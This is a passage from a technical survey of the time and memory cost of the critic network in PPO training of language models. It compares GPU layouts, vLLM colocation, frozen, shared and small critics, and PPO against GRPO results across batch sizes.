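| Zhu and colleagues | Coding agent, tool time included | Qwen3-8B, 40 GPUs | 82% | 1.18 |

An equal-sized critic could reduce training speed by a third or more for chat and other short responses. For reasoning with limits of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the possible gain from removing the critic ranges from 9 to 43%, and for agents it is at most about 30%.

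The table probably understates the typical gain somewhat. Most of these profiles come from papers on speeding up generation, and researchers working on that have a reason to choose workloads where generation is slow.

Removing the critic can also save no time if rollout and training run at the same time on separate GPUs. In Zhu and colleagues' setup, which works this way, rollout takes at least 4.5 times as long as the 164-second update. If a critic doubled the update to 328 seconds, the extra work would run while the training GPUs are otherwise idle, so removing it would not shorten the run.

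## Frameworks, GPU placement and vLLM colocation

The time a critic adds to a training step depends on which GPUs run it and what those GPUs would otherwise be doing. Training frameworks use three main layouts. The models can take turns on the same GPUs (colocation), different jobs can have separate pools of GPUs, or generation can continue on its own GPUs while the policy trains (asynchronous training).

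### What a critic costs in each layout

In a colocated step, the generation engine loads the newest policy weights, reserves space for the KV cache and generates all the responses. The reference model, reward model and critic then score the responses, and the policy and critic update one after the other. The critic's forward pass and update add directly to step time. The critic also occupies memory on every GPU, often for the whole step. *ReaL*, for example, moves weights and KV cache on and off the GPUs as needed but keeps gradients and optimizer states, which make up 14 of a critic's 16 bytes per parameter, in place until the run ends.

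With separate pools, one group of GPUs generates the responses and then waits while other groups score them and train. The policy and critic can update at the same time, so an equal-sized critic adds little time, but it needs its own GPUs, which are idle during generation. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the open-source framework verl, gives an example in which the policy's and critic's GPUs are idle a third of the time. If generation and policy training run on different GPUs, the system also has to send the new policy weights to the generation GPUs after every update. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, that means sending 140 GB, which can take up to 36.4% of the step time. The critic adds nothing to this transfer because it never generates text.

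In asynchronous training, the generation GPUs keep generating text with slightly older weights while the training GPUs work on an earlier batch. Each step takes as long as the slower of generation and training, so a critic adds time only if it makes training slower than generation.

The table compares the layouts on a cluster of 16 GPUs. Each step needs 640 GPU-seconds for generation, 320 for the policy's other work and 320 for the critic. The comparison is based on the optimistic assumption that adding GPUs to a job shortens it in proportion.

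| Layout | How PPO uses 16 GPUs | PPO step | Step without a critic, 16 GPUs | GPUs needed to match PPO's speed without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated | All 16 do each job in turn | 80 s | 60 s | 12 |
| Separate pools | 8 generate, then 4 train the policy while 4 train the critic | 160 s | 120 s | 12 |
| Asynchronous | 8 generate while 8 train both networks | 80 s | 64 s | 12 |

The critic accounts for a quarter of the work in every layout. Under colocation, removing it shortens the training step immediately. In the other two layouts, removing it frees GPUs but doesn't shorten the step until the developer gives those GPUs other work. The developer can also return them, which saves money instead of time.

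Asynchronous training can be slower than synchronous training. NVIDIA's *performance summary* for its NeMo RL framework includes GRPO runs with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16 GPUs. A synchronous step took 221 seconds, while an asynchronous step, in which generation used weights from one step earlier, took 301 seconds.

The fastest layout for PPO depends on the size of the cluster. Sheng and colleagues tested several layouts on up to 128 A100s with a fixed batch size. Colocation was fastest from 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, each GPU had less work and spent relatively more time communicating, so separate pools could be faster. With 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, the fastest layout gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the critic and 16 each to the reference and reward models. With a 13-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter critic, the fastest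 layout gave the critic 64 of the 128 GPUs.

### How vLLM shares a GPU with training

vLLM normally runs as a server with GPUs to itself. At start-up it claims a set fraction of each GPU's memory. The policy weights and working buffers go there first, and the rest holds the KV cache. When the cache is full, further responses have to wait, so the memory fraction limits how many responses vLLM can write at once.

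Colocated vLLM shares GPU memory with the training data. Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* (2025), the post that introduced colocation in TRL, includes an example script that allots vLLM 0.3 of the GPU's memory, or 24 GB on an 80 GB GPU. Too low a fraction leaves memory unused, while too high a fraction can make training run out of memory.

After every update, vLLM needs the new policy weights. TRL's older server mode ran vLLM as a separate program and communicated with it over HTTP. In colocated mode, vLLM runs inside the training process, which calls it directly. An example in vLLM's documentation lets vLLM workers read the trainer's tensors directly from GPU memory, so the weights don't have to cross a network.

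The weights may still need rearranging, because training and generation often divide a model among GPUs differently. Sheng and colleagues designed the two arrangements to overlap, so each GPU could reuse the weights it already held. This shortened the changeover by 11.7 seconds on average compared with other frameworks, and by up to 78.2 seconds for 70-billion-parameter models.

Sleep mode lets training use vLLM's memory between generation phases. At level 1, vLLM moves its weights to CPU memory and discards the KV cache. At level 2, it discards both. Hugging Face chose level 2 for GRPO because the old weights are useless after an update. In June 2025, Hugging Face had not fully merged sleep mode into TRL because of a bug that crashed the program at the end of training.

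TRL has changed considerably since the post, which describes version 0.18. Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* page covers version 1.8, which supports vLLM 0.16 to 0.24. The page presents vLLM as a way to speed up generation in online methods such as GRPO and online DPO. A developer who compares PPO and GRPO in TRL should check that both use vLLM. Otherwise, the difference in generation speed could look like a saving from dropping the critic.

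### Turning the critic's memory into KV cache

Without a critic, the developer can give vLLM a larger share of each GPU's memory. More responses then fit in the KV cache, so vLLM reads the policy weights fewer times for the same amount of text.

PPO with four 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, fully sharded across eight 80 GB GPUs, puts 36.1 GB of model data on each GPU, or 20.1 GB without the critic. This example assumes that training needs another 20 GB per GPU for activations and buffers. vLLM also keeps a full 16.1 GB copy of the policy on each GPU. With the model dimensions listed in *ReaL*, the KV cache takes about 131 kB per token, or 1.07 GB for an 8,192-token response.

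The table gives the memory available to vLLM and the number of full-length responses it can hold on each GPU. The generation speed-up comes from the time needed to read the weights and caches for each new token. Generation takes half of PPO's total step time, and the critic takes half of the rest.

| Setting | PPO | Without a critic | Generation speed-up | Step speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sleep mode | 24 GB, 7 responses | 40 GB, 22 responses | 1.87 | 1.93 |
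| Sleep mode | 40 GB, 22 responses | 56 GB, 37 responses | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| No sleep mode, gradients and optimizer states in CPU memory | 52 GB, 33 responses | 54 GB, 35 responses | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Sleep mode, all training data in CPU memory during generation | 76 GB, 55 responses | 76 GB, 55 responses | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Without sleep mode, vLLM's memory and the peak training memory must fit on the GPU at the same time. PPO then has room for only seven long responses, so freeing the critic's 16 GB makes a large difference. Dropping the critic saves almost as much time by speeding up generation as by removing the critic's own computation.

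Sleep mode removes much of this advantage. The activations are gone by the time generation starts, so vLLM can use their space (with 4 GB left spare in the table). The critic's weights, gradients and optimizer states still take up room, but PPO can now hold 22 responses, as many as the critic-free method could hold without sleep mode. A developer could therefore keep the critic and match that generation speed by turning on sleep mode.

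Offloading reduces the advantage further. With gradients and optimizer states in CPU memory, the critic's weights take only 2 GB per GPU. If all the training state leaves the GPU during generation, dropping the critic frees no memory for the KV cache, although it shortens the transfers to and from the CPU. The table doesn't include transfer times.

These generation speed-ups are close to the most a developer could expect. They require a long queue of responses, such as a batch of 1,024 (128 per GPU). If all the responses fit in the cache, extra space has no effect. Shorter responses need less cache, and with enough of them in progress, arithmetic becomes the limit instead of memory bandwidth. The gain also shrinks on larger clusters. Full sharding across 64 GPUs leaves only 2 GB of critic data on each, so removing the critic would speed up generation by about 2% even without sleep mode.

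Extra memory can also speed up generation by allowing each copy of the policy to be split across fewer GPUs. Sheng and colleagues gave the KV cache whatever memory remained after loading the models. On 16 GPUs, splitting each copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy across two GPUs instead of eight cut generation time by 60.3%. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, splitting each copy across four GPUs cut it by 36.4%. Using fewer GPUs per copy brought no further gain because each GPU then had to hold a larger KV cache. They did not repeat the test without a critic, so it is unclear how much the critic's memory use contributed to that limit.

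### Colocated vLLM measured in TRL

Hugging Face compared colocation with server mode for GRPO. On a machine with eight GPUs, server mode used seven for training and one for vLLM, while colocation used all eight for both. The post gives the largest speed-up in each set of tests:

| Model | What varied | Largest speed-up from colocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Batch size | 1.43 |
| 7B | Batch size | 1.35 |
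| 7B | Number of GPUs sharing one copy of the policy in vLLM | 1.73 |
| 72B | Nothing, one comparison with four fewer GPUs | 1.26 |

For the smaller models, Hugging Face scaled server-mode throughput up by 8/7 because only seven GPUs were training. Without this adjustment, colocation's gains of 1.43× and 1.73× would be about 1.63× and 1.98×, which are the relevant figures for someone choosing between the two modes on one eight-GPU machine.

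Colocation helped more with larger batches. Splitting each copy of the policy across more GPUs slowed the 1.5-billion-parameter model because the GPUs had to communicate more. It sped up the 7-billion-parameter model, probably because splitting the weights left more room for the KV cache on each GPU.

The 72-billion-parameter run combined level 2 sleep with full sharding and offloaded optimizer states. Its training rewards were nearly identical to those in server mode, and the two trained models performed about equally on a mathematics benchmark. With the same settings, the optimizer states of an equal-sized critic would also be in CPU memory, so removing the critic would free relatively little GPU memory for the KV cache.

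All these runs used GRPO, so they measure the effect of colocation on a method that already has no critic. A speed-up of 1.26 to 1.73 times is about as large as the calculated gain from removing a critic in many of the profiles in the previous section. A benchmark that switched from PPO to GRPO and to colocated vLLM at the same time could not separate the two effects.

### Better execution plans in ReaL

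*ReaL* searches for a fast execution plan, which assigns GPUs to each of PPO's six calls and specifies how to divide the model among those GPUs. Its comparison plan divides every model across all GPUs in the same way, a common approach in pretraining.

The PPO profiles in the previous section used this comparison plan. For the 7-billion-parameter policy and critic on two eight-GPU machines, the better plan cut the step from 122.6 to 64.0 seconds and generation from 44.2 to 16.3 seconds. The policy trained on one machine in 26.6 seconds while the critic trained on the other in 28.1 seconds. In the comparison plan, the policy trained alone on both machines and took 24.7 seconds, so the eight extra GPUs saved only about two seconds.

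| Change | 7B policy and 7B critic, 16 GPUs | 70B policy and 7B critic, 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Better plan, critic stays | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| Remove the critic under the comparison plan | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Remove the critic under the better plan | 1.11 to 1.44 | 1.07 |

The first row uses measured step times, and the others subtract the critic's measured times. In the last row, the range for the 7-billion-parameter models depends on how the critic's machine is used. If it sits idle during the update, the step falls only from 64.0 to 57.8 seconds. If the policy trains on both machines and its update takes half as long, the step falls to about 44.5 seconds. The comparison plan shows that halving the update time is hard.

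At both sizes, improving the plan therefore saved more time than removing the critic under the original plan would have.

The search also helped algorithms without a critic. *ReaL* tested ReMax, GRPO and DPO with a 70-billion-parameter policy on 16 machines (128 GPUs). The better plans raised throughput by 87% on average over the comparison plans. ReMax gained most because the better plans generated its greedy and sampled responses concurrently. GRPO gained less because its groups made the batch eight times as large. Arithmetic then became the main limit, so reducing memory reads and communication helped less.

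The 87% comes from comparing two plans for the same algorithm, so it is not a speed-up over PPO. It supports the earlier calculation that much of ReMax's extra time comes from generating its two responses separately.

### Comparing frameworks with algorithms

Sheng and colleagues compared verl with three other frameworks, using equal-sized models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. All prompts and responses had 1,024 tokens, and no run offloaded optimizer states. For PPO, verl's throughput was on average 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF, 3.67 times that of DeepSpeed-Chat and 12.52 times that of NeMo-Aligner. NeMo-Aligner was so much slower because it generated text without a KV cache.

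Removing a critic cannot change throughput that much within one framework. In an example from the same paper, generating text and training the policy took 58.9% of a verl step. Even if the critic took all the remaining time, removing it would make the step only 1.7 times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller because the reference and reward models also use part of that time, and ReMax would have to generate its greedy responses as well.

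With 7-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, verl was 1.68 times as fast as OpenRLHF for PPO and 1.53 times as fast for ReMax, so ReMax's throughput relative to PPO's was about 10% higher in OpenRLHF than in verl. OpenRLHF put each model on its own GPUs in these tests, so dropping the critic may have freed GPUs for other work. A 2025 post on the vLLM blog describes how all of OpenRLHF's components can now share one group of GPUs, which makes the 2024 ratios a poor guide to current versions.

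Later comparisons still found large differences between frameworks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested verl and TRL with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. On an internal task, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU, 2.5 times TRL's 1,854. On school mathematics, verl processed 1,500, about 2.1 times TRL's 730.

*DistFlow* (2025) introduced a framework that trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters 1.09 to 1.64 times as fast as verl for PPO with an equal-sized critic, and up to 2.62 times as fast for GRPO. The paper attributes the larger gain to the greater volume of data in its GRPO runs, which verl sent through one central process. In a complete GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter model, however, the framework shortened training by only 21%, making it about 1.27 times as fast.

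A profile in *DistFlow* shows how data transfer can increase the time a critic adds to training. In one GRPO step on 32 GPUs, the reference model's forward pass took 33.2 seconds in verl. Only 7.3 seconds of that was computation, and most of the rest was spent sending data to the GPUs. The same pass took 6.5 seconds in the paper's new framework. A critic of equal size would need a similar forward pass and an update like the policy's. If the update's computation took equally long in both frameworks, the critic would add about 98 seconds to the step in verl and 39 seconds in the new framework. Removing it would make the step about 1.55 times as fast in verl and 1.43 times as fast in the new framework.

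The next table compares these effects. It also includes *D-VLA* (2026), which measured PPO and GRPO in three frameworks with the same starting model and batch size. That test used a robot-control model in a simulator, where time is spent on different work than in text generation.

| Source | Framework or plan changes, algorithm stays | Critic goes, framework stays |
|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 3.25 to 12.52 on average, PPO | At most 1.7 |
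| *ReaL*, 7B policy and critic | 1.92, PPO | 1.34 |
| *ReaL*, 70B policy, 7B critic | 1.43, PPO | 1.10 |
| *DistFlow*, profiled GRPO step | About 1.95 | 1.43 to 1.55 |
| *D-VLA*, robot control | 1.05 for PPO, 1.33 for GRPO | 1.31 to 1.67 |

The *ReaL* rows take the critic's effect from the comparison plan, and the *DistFlow* row includes the estimates above. Only *D-VLA* measured the algorithm effect directly, by running both methods. In all the language-model rows, the choice of framework or plan matters more than the critic. How much more is uncertain, because developers can usually tune their own framework better than a competitor's.

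In the robot-control results, by contrast, GRPO in the slowest framework had higher throughput than PPO in the fastest, at 230.3 against 183.6 environments per second. Switching from PPO to GRPO multiplied throughput by 1.31 in the slowest framework and by 1.67 in the fastest. But PPO had the higher success rate in all three frameworks after the same number of training iterations, so GRPO may not have reached a given success rate sooner, despite its higher throughput.

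## Experiments that change only the critic

The critic's memory use and training time are easier to isolate when an experiment changes only the critic and keeps the framework, batch size and use of offloading fixed. *Unlocking the Critic* comes close to this by comparing ordinary PPO with Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), a variant that reuses a critic from an earlier PPO run without training it further. Other researchers still train a critic but make it smaller or let it share weights with the policy.

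### Freezing the critic

Both runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, using verl on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The critic was as large as the policy. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight responses of up to 5,120 tokens per prompt, and updated the weights once. Neither run used a KL penalty, so neither needed a reference model.

PPO got its rewards from an answer checker, while RFPO got them from the frozen critic. The critic's prediction at the last token was corrected for response length and converted to a pass-or-fail reward. The forward pass that produced this prediction also produced the baseline, so the reward needed no extra computation. The table gives median times over the first 300 steps.

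| Part of the step | PPO | RFPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 181 s | 176 s |
| Old log-probabilities | 43 s | 42 s |
| Critic forward pass | 38 s | 37 s |
| Advantages and weight transfer | 6 s | 6 s |
| Policy update | 160 s | 156 s |
| Critic update | 151 s | none |
| Whole step | 582 s | 421 s |

(The parts do not add up exactly because each figure is a median.)

Freezing the critic made each step 1.38 times as fast and cut the GPU time for 300 steps from 388 to 281 hours. The critic update accounts for 151 of the 161 seconds saved per step. The rest probably comes from slightly shorter responses, since RFPO processed 2% fewer tokens per step. Throughput in tokens per second rose by a factor of 1.36.

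These timings also support the operation counts. Both networks used activation checkpointing, so an update should take about four times as long as a forward pass. The measured ratio was 4.0 for the critic and 3.7 for the policy. By the same count, freezing the critic should remove 40% of the work outside generation, and it removed 39% of the time.

### The step with no critic at all

RFPO still loads and runs its critic. Subtracting the critic's forward pass and update from the PPO step leaves 393 seconds. That is 1.48 times as fast as PPO, and 300 steps would take 262 GPU-hours. Generation took 31% of the PPO step, so the formula 2/(1 + g) predicts a speedup of 1.53. The prediction is slightly high because the formula assumes the critic takes half of the time outside generation, when it took 47%.

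RLOO or GRPO could run at about this speed with the same 1,024 trajectories per step. ReMax would also need one greedy response for every eight sampled ones, which would add at most about 23 seconds and lower the speed-up over PPO to about 1.40.

The critic would matter more in a leaner version of the same run. With only one update per batch, the separate pass for old log-probabilities computes numbers that the policy update computes anyway. Skipping it would shorten the step with or without a critic, and raise the speed-up from 1.48 to 1.54. Training more times on each batch would raise it further, to roughly 1.74 with four passes, because the critic would be updated in every pass while generation took no longer. But repeated updates often failed in this setting. Of 29 earlier runs with more than one update per batch, 23 became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 runs with a single update. (These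 runs also differed in other ways, such as their starting models and rewards.)

In a second pair of runs, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens, PPO took 490 seconds per step and RFPO took 395, a speed-up of only 1.24. RFPO avoided a critic update of 134 seconds, but its policy produced longer responses, which offset part of the saving by increasing generation time to 162 seconds, compared with 135 for PPO. Switching to GRPO could also make responses longer or shorter, and this change could not be predicted by counting operations.

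### Less memory saved than the formula predicts

| Peak memory per GPU | PPO | RFPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated (live data) | 22.0 GB | 18.9 GB | 3.1 GB, or 14% |
| Reserved by PyTorch | 32.4 GB | 23.0 GB | 9.4 GB, or 29% |

Both percentage reductions are much smaller than the 46% calculated for ReMax. According to the formula, freezing this critic would save 7.0 GB per GPU, and removing its weights too would save another 1.0 GB.

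*Unlocking the Critic* attributes the other 2.4 GB of the fall in reserved memory to the critic's activations, but the change in allocated memory doesn't fit that explanation. If all the critic's training data had been on the GPUs at the peak, allocated memory should also have fallen by at least 7 GB, but it fell by only 3.1 GB.

Part of the critic's data may already have been in CPU memory when usage peaked, although the paper's list of settings does not include offloading. The gap between reserved and allocated memory shrank from 10.4 to 4.1 GB, so about two-thirds of the fall in reserved memory may have been space that PyTorch had reserved but was not using.

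The freed memory did not contribute to the speed-up, because both runs used the same batch size.

### Accuracy and the cost of preparing the critic

After 300 steps, the two models scored almost the same on average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts at each problem. The first three tests are mathematics competitions, and GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

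| Test | Starting policy | PPO | RFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 22.7% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 21.0% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.4% | 73.6% | 70.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.9% | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| Average | 40.0% | 41.8% | 41.1% |

This is weak evidence that the two methods learn equally fast, because neither model improved much. PPO gained 1.8 points on average and RFPO gained 1.1. The largest difference was on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

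On the training problems, PPO's success rate rose from 52.2% to 55.8%, while RFPO's rose from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. RFPO may therefore need more steps to reach a given success rate, which would offset some of the time it saves per step. With the 4,096-token limit, RFPO averaged slightly higher than PPO on two competition tests over the run, at 47.6% compared with 46.6%.

RFPO also needs a good critic before it starts. This one came from 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which took 901 GPU-hours of training and 38 of validation. Not all of that time should be attributed to the critic, because the same run produced the starting policy for both methods. But a developer who did the run only to get a critic would need about nine 300-step RFPO runs, each saving 107 GPU-hours, to make up for it.

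GRPO needs no such preparation. Its advantage estimates also differ from RFPO's, so the accuracy results don't show how well GRPO would learn, though the timings are a good guide to how much time it would save per step.

### One base model for four roles

A smaller critic can save time even if it isn't frozen. Based on the RFPO timings, a critic a quarter of the policy's size would take about 47 seconds per step instead of 189. The whole step would then take about 440 seconds, which is three-quarters of the saving from removing the critic entirely.

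In an early attempt from 2023, Santacroce and colleagues shared weights instead. Their Hydra-PPO reduces the four frozen copies of the base model in the LoRA version of PPO to one. That copy acts as the policy with one adapter on, as the critic with the other on, and as the reference and reward models with both off. A second version, J-Hydra-PPO, uses a single adapter for the policy and the critic.

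The memory and time measurements are for Llama-7B on eight A100s, with sequences of 800 tokens. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the other methods, and the results were averaged over four datasets.

| | LoRA-PPO | Hydra-PPO | J-Hydra-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size per GPU | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model memory per GPU | 53.2 GB | 15.9 GB | 14.3 GB |
| Activation memory per GPU | 12.5 GB | 52.8 GB | 51.4 GB |
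| Total memory per GPU | 68.0 GB | 71.1 GB | 67.9 GB |
| Generation and scoring, per sample | 17.23 s | 4.88 s | 4.63 s |
| Updates, per sample | 1.52 s | 1.59 s | 0.38 s |
| Win rate | 50.7% | 55.5% | 46.5% |

Hydra-PPO cut model memory by 70%, and a larger batch used the freed memory. Time per sample fell by 65%, from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. All of that reduction came from generation and scoring, where the larger batch used the GPUs more efficiently. Sharing weights saved the critic's memory but not its computation, because the critic still ran through the whole base model, and updates therefore took slightly longer per sample than before.

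Hydra-PPO also merged other models besides the critic. It got the reference model from the policy and the reward model from the critic by switching adapters off, which saved about 20% of memory by itself. LoRA-PPO's 17 seconds per sample came from a 2023 framework that ran one sample at a time on each GPU, so a modern generation engine would leave much less time to save.

J-Hydra-PPO saved computation because one update trained both the policy and the critic. But it had the lowest win rate, and Santacroce and colleagues needed several attempts to find settings that worked. They suspect that combining the two networks made PPO's usual instability worse.

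Hydra-PPO's higher win rate can't be credited to the shared critic alone, because Hydra-PPO also started from a different model and seems to have had a better reward model. With the smaller OPT-1.3B, LoRA-PPO had the higher win rate, at 56.6% compared with Hydra-PPO's 52.3%.

### Two small critics for a large policy

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, paired a 14-billion-parameter policy with two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each, and averaged the critics' predictions to get the baseline for PPO. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them hardly helps. The researchers therefore trained each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt to make their predictions differ.

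Replacing the full-size critic with two small ones lowered peak memory by 20% and shortened each step by about 20 seconds. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting resource use as similar to GRPO's. But at 16 bytes per parameter, the calculated memory for weights, gradients and optimizer states is about 278 GB for the policy and two small critics, somewhat more than GRPO's 224 GB, while PPO with a full-size critic needs 448 GB.

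The small critics probably come closer to GRPO in training time. Both run a forward pass on every response, but each trains on only half of them. With the four training passes per batch that Liu and colleagues used, the two together need about an eighth of the computation of a full-size critic, based on the operation count. If the 20 seconds saved account for the other seven-eighths, removing both critics would save only about 3 more seconds per step.

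A critic can be too small, though. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic worked for an 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger policy needed either one critic with 4 billion parameters or two with 1.7 billion each. Larger critics still gave better results, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the largest that fits in memory.

On four mathematics benchmarks, their method scored about 3 points higher than GRPO on average. The best results came from two 4-billion-parameter critics, which need considerably more memory than the two 1.7-billion-parameter critics. The method also changes how the policy learns, for example by ignoring the advantages at the 20% of tokens where the two critics agree most. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, this change alone added about 6 points. The higher scores therefore do not show that small critics are better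 than large ones, or better than none.

### Reading the value from the policy

*SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate critic but keeps a learned value. It reserves two entries in the policy's vocabulary that the policy never generates as text, and uses the difference between the scores the model gives them as the predicted reward. The training code reads this value before and after each of an agent's turns, and one update trains the model both to act and to predict.

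The experiments compared SAPO with PPO on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both methods used the same batch size and calculated advantages turn by turn. SAPO lowered peak memory by 15.2 to 35.6% across the two tasks and two model sizes. On ALFWorld, it also shortened each training step by 22.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 23.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

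The critic's separate computation took about a quarter of the time for each PPO step, so removing value learning entirely would have made the step about 1.33 times as fast, barely more than the speed-up SAPO achieved.

The largest memory reduction was 49.5 GB, from 139.1 to 89.6 GB, on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one H200 GPU. A critic of that size needs only about 25 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer states. The other half of the reduction must have come from elsewhere, such as the critic's activations or memory that PyTorch reserved.

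The next table gives success rates after 150 steps. Every method used 128 trajectories per step, which GRPO and RLOO divided into 16 groups of eight.

| Task and policy size | PPO | SAPO | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 93.0% | 94.6% | 72.8% | 69.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 95.8% | 96.1% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 97.9% | 98.7% | 83.8% | – |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 65.6% | 66.0% | 56.8% | 52.1% |
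| WebShop, 7B | 82.3% | 83.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| WebShop, 14B | 84.8% | 84.4% | 77.2% | – |

SAPO scored within about 2 points of PPO on every task, and both did much better than the critic-free methods. On these tasks, a developer could avoid most of the memory and training time a separate critic requires without losing its benefit to learning.

SAPO succeeded where J-Hydra-PPO had failed, but its performance depended on the scale of the rewards. When Liang and colleagues trained the value prediction on rewards of up to 10 instead of scaling them down to a maximum of 1, the smallest model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 94.6% to 80.5%. They suggest that predicting large numbers requires large changes in the model's scores, which interferes with the text it generates.

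### A full-size critic for a 122-billion-parameter policy

Yang and colleagues kept a full-size critic when training Tencent's T1, an agent that works in a command-line terminal. They moved training data to CPU memory so that the policy and critic could take turns on the same GPUs, but each network still had to fit within 95 GiB per GPU by itself.

After the first joint update ran out of memory, they worked out a formula for the memory each sharding plan would need. By this formula, the optimizer states of the experts, which hold about 95% of the parameters, take up the same memory per GPU under every plan, so only adding GPUs reduces it. Activation memory was easier to reduce, and splitting each trajectory across four GPUs instead of two made room for trajectories of 84,000 tokens.

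A training step took about 57 minutes, with about 16 for generation and 41 for training. The system is designed to overlap the two, but the reported step is as long as both together. If the critic took half of the training time, removing it would shorten the step to about 37 minutes, a speed-up of 1.56. The critic would therefore add a lot of time to a large run, and Wei and colleagues found that critics are worthwhile at small compute budgets but give diminishing returns at larger ones.

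Yang and colleagues kept the critic because they expected running tasks in groups of attempts to be inefficient for long tasks. With a critic, each step could use 512 different tasks with one trajectory each. The system started 560 trajectories and cancelled the slowest 48 so they would not hold up the step. GRPO would have to run each task several times and wait for the slowest trajectory in every group. Many groups on hard tasks would also be wasted because every attempt would earn the same reward.

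They also tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward and number of GPUs. The model trained with GRPO solved 51.7% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of terminal work, after both 10 and 20 steps. The model trained with PPO started at 49.4% and reached 56.2% after 10 steps and 64.0% after 110. The difference at step 10 is only four tasks, and they report no later GRPO scores, so the trial is weak evidence that GRPO would have ended up behind.

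The critic needed a warm-up here too. Before the main run, Yang and colleagues trained a policy and a critic for one pass over about 14,600 other tasks and kept only the critic. In an earlier run without this warm-up, the critic's predictions were so poor that subtracting them made the advantages noisier than using no baseline in 30 of the 58 recorded steps.

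## Comparisons at equal quality

A faster step shortens the whole run only if the policy doesn't need too many more trajectories to reach the same score. The timings of the frozen-critic experiment (RFPO) imply a speed-up of about 1.48, so a critic-free method could use about 48% more trajectories there and finish in the same time. For the terminal agents that Wei and colleagues trained, the estimated speed-up of about 1.2 allows only about 20% more. Liang and colleagues, who also trained agents, found GRPO and RLOO far behind PPO after an equal number of trajectories.

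### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes only how the training code computes the advantage. The critic-based and critic-free methods should have the same policy objective, including the rule for tokens whose probabilities have changed since they were generated. This rule can matter more than the critic. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems using Python. Standard GRPO scored 84.2% on the AIME 2025 competition before its training collapsed at about 160 steps. With a stricter rule, which ignores every token whose probability ratio falls outside a set range, GRPO trained stably and reached 93.5%. Switching to their critic-based method added a further 3.8 points.

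Both methods also need careful tuning. PPO has more settings than GRPO, and Ahmadian and colleagues saw its reward fall steadily as they lowered λ, so a badly tuned PPO run can make any critic-free method look good. Both methods should run on the same hardware and use the same generation engine. The test should measure the training time needed to reach a fixed score, including any time spent preparing the critic. In the ReMax and RLOO benchmarks, quality was close to PPO's, but neither benchmark tested whether that held at other batch sizes.

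### PPO and GRPO at many batch sizes

Wei and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their November 2026 study covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The rest trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "cheetah" run.

| | Maths | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
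| Training tasks | 10,000 | About 14,100 |
| Length limit | 4,096 tokens per response | 65,536 tokens and 64 turns |
| Trajectories per update (B) | 4 to 4,096 | 128, 512 or 2,048 |
| Policy updates per run | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 3 | 1 |

PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, with a masking rule like the one Hou and colleagues used, and trained on the same number of trajectories per update. GRPO used up to 16 trajectories per prompt, while PPO used one.

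The PPO runs differed in how much they relied on the critic. Wei and colleagues set λ according to the length H of each trajectory:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

A larger α gives more weight to the actual reward and less to the critic's predictions at later tokens. At the first token of a long response, the actual reward's weight is almost zero with α = 0.1, about 14% with α = 0.5 and about 51% with α = 1.5.

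They tried two learning rates for the critic and one or two critic passes per batch. They used the same policy learning rate for both methods and every batch size. This keeps the comparison simple, but larger batches often allow a higher learning rate, so the policy may have improved less per update in the large-batch runs than it could have.

The table gives average test scores. The maths scores cover five benchmarks, and the terminal scores cover two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite.

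| Task | B | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
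| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
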